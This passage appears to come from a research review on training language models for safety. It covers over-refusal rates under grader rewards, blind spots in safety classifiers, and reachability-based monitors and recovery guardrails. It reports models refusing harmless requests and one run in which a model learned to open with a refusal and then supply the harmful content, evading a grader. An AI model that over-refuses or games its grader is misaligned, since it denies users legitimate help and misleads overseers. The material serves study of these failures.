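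Over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, was still a problem in 2026. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Llama and Qwen, with a commercial grader called Jev that returns the probability p that an answer is harmful. Answers to harmful prompts earned a reward of 1 − p. Answers to other prompts earned 1 − r, where r is the probability that the answer was a refusal. In a second version, they earned a helpfulness score minus r. Each cell below gives results from two training runs that differ only in random seed.

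| Model and reward | Harmful requests that succeed | Refusals of harmless requests that look harmful | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, safety and refusal scores | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, original | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
| Qwen, safety and refusal scores | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
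| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

After training, Qwen refused far more harmless requests, even though the reward explicitly discouraged this. The helpfulness score improved answers but didn't reliably reduce refusals, and refusal rates differed by up to 44 percentage points under identical rewards.

False alarms probably contribute to refusals of harmless requests. When Lee and colleagues passed Jev's uncertain verdicts on harmful prompts to another grader, gpt-4o-mini, Llama's refusal rate on the harmless requests rose to 49.7% and 39.3%. In a separate check, gpt-4o-mini flagged 58% of the harmless answers in Jev's uncertain range. Graders can also favour refusal when they compare answers. In an example from *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), an agent got a harmless request that it could fulfil using files in its environment. The judge gave 2.5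 points to an answer based on the files, 2.0 to a refusal, and less than 2.0 to two attempts that ignored the files.

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026), which concerns models that handle images as well as text, subtracts a penalty for over-refusal directly:

R = w_s · safety + w_h · helpfulness − w_o · over-refusal + w_e · efficiency

Efficiency means asking the user fewer clarifying questions. When the weights w_s and w_o were nearly equal, the model swung between refusing too much and complying unsafely. The remedy was to make the safety weight much larger.

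Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, trace part of the problem to how models reason before they answer. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts. The models rarely considered a harmful course in their reasoning, and when they did, their answers tended to become harmful too. Kim and Kumar argue that a model can't tell an ambiguous request from a malicious one without thinking the harmful reading through. For harmful prompts, their reward is

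min(harmfulness of the reasoning, 0.3) + (1 − harmfulness of the answer)

Applying the total reward to every token made the reasoning more harmful than necessary, even on harmless prompts, and worsened the answers to those prompts. Training became stable when the reasoning tokens received only the first term and the answer tokens only the second. The resulting 1.5-billion-parameter model had the best balance of safety and refusals among the open models of its size tested. A drawback of deliberately rewarding harmful reasoning is that anyone who can read the reasoning is exposed to harmful content.

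### When the grader is wrong

A model whose grader misses some kinds of harm learns from a wrong failure set, like the robot vacuum without rear bumpers. Before training, Lee and colleagues checked the safety classifier Jev against human labels. It confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers as safe, and it never confidently flagged a harmless one. Adding a second grader helps less when the two graders' errors overlap. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, missed 15 of the same 30 answers, compared with about three expected if the errors were independent.

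They then measured whether training moved harm into this blind spot, using other graders that had no influence on the reward. In the main Llama run, harmful answers that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of answers to harmful prompts. This share fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward, and the drop was statistically significant in seven. It usually fell more slowly than the harm Jev could detect, so Jev could not detect a growing share of the harm that remained.

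Turning the probability into a yes-or-no reward reversed this. With a reward of 1 for p below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs. A standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the success rate of harmful requests still fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no reward more often gives different answers the same score. The training method compares eight answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing from them if all eight earn the same reward. This happened for 92% of harmful prompts with the yes-or-no reward and for 70–75% with the probability.

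The model learned another trick when an open classifier, WildGuard, supplied the reward. In one run, passed harm rose from 0.95% to 2.01% according to one of the two checking graders. Most of the answers behind the rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. The other checking grader missed most of these answers.

Human judgement doesn't settle every case either. Two annotators reviewed 200 answers from late in training. Of the answers that Jev had confidently passed and a checking grader had flagged, only 13.3% had a final human label of harmful, and the annotators' agreement was low. Borderline violations of a content policy are harder for people to judge than whether a car has hit the curb. Of the ten confidently passed answers labelled harmful, the frontier models gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5.5 each caught one.

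*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) points out that a flaw in the grader affects training only if the policy produces responses that the grader wrongly rewards. In its study of graders that compare answers with a reference solution, 19 of 174,760 responses sampled before training matched any of 14 known families of tricks. Harmful answers that a safety grader passes are less unusual, and a model may already produce them in ordinary conversation before training.

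### Reachability in generated text

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply the margin backup to single answers. Their state z is the model's internal representation of the latest token, and the margin is

g = 0.5 − (probability that the text so far is offensive)

where the probability comes from a classifier trained on tweets. The value V follows the discounted form of that backup, but without the maximum over actions, because the next state is whatever the model would write by itself. A negative value therefore means that the model is heading for offensive text, not that such text is unavoidable.

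The monitor correctly classified 98% of Llama 2's offensive completions and 75% of its inoffensive ones. If 14% of completions are offensive, as in one of the Llama 2 test sets, about 61% of the monitor's alarms would be false. A simpler version, trained only on the label of the finished text, correctly classified 96% of offensive completions and 84% of inoffensive ones, but usually flagged offensive text later.

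Karnik and Bansal also used the values to steer the model by nudging its internal state whenever V fell below a threshold. Across five models, this made 54% to 85% of the completions that would have been offensive inoffensive. However, the same classifier defined the margin and judged the result, and the completions became less coherent with the prompt.

### Reachability for agents that act

Irrecoverable states matter again once a model takes actions in the world. A model that steers a car towards an obstacle can't make the situation safe by refusing to continue. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) therefore build a safety filter for language-model agents that includes a recovery policy.

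Pandya and colleagues distinguish the true state of the world, s, from the agent's latent state, z, which encodes its recent observations and actions as text. The margin g depends on s, so it measures outcomes instead of wording. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and for a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. Training uses the discounted backup of Fisac and colleagues, including the maximum over actions, but the network has to predict the margin from text. Pandya and colleagues trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters this way. It serves as both critic and recovery policy, and it can protect other models without access to their weights.

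In simulated driving, the learned guardrail reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 85.2% for one with access to the true state and 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training. But the learned guardrail's critic was too optimistic, detecting only 56% of the actions after which the guardrail's own recovery policy failed.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a conventional guardrail, which predicts whether the next action will cause a failure and stops the agent if so. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, and the guardrail didn't help the agents reach the goal more often. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because forbidding only the actions that lead straight into the failure set meant the alarm came too late to recover.

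The other tests are less conclusive. A shopping agent had to get a cart under $50 by removing at most five items, and the guardrail succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o without training. In a driving simulation, the guardrail advised the driver, played by a language model, instead of steering. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4% of runs, but only from 67.8% to 57.1% with a driver that followed only urgent-sounding advice. The guardrail's prompt already contained the correct action, so this test measured only how well it could persuade the driver.

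Training such a guardrail requires a simulator that reliably detects when harm has occurred, and Pandya and colleagues note that many agent tasks lack one. Their guardrail also works only for the failure set it was trained on, so a user with a different idea of harm would need a new guardrail.
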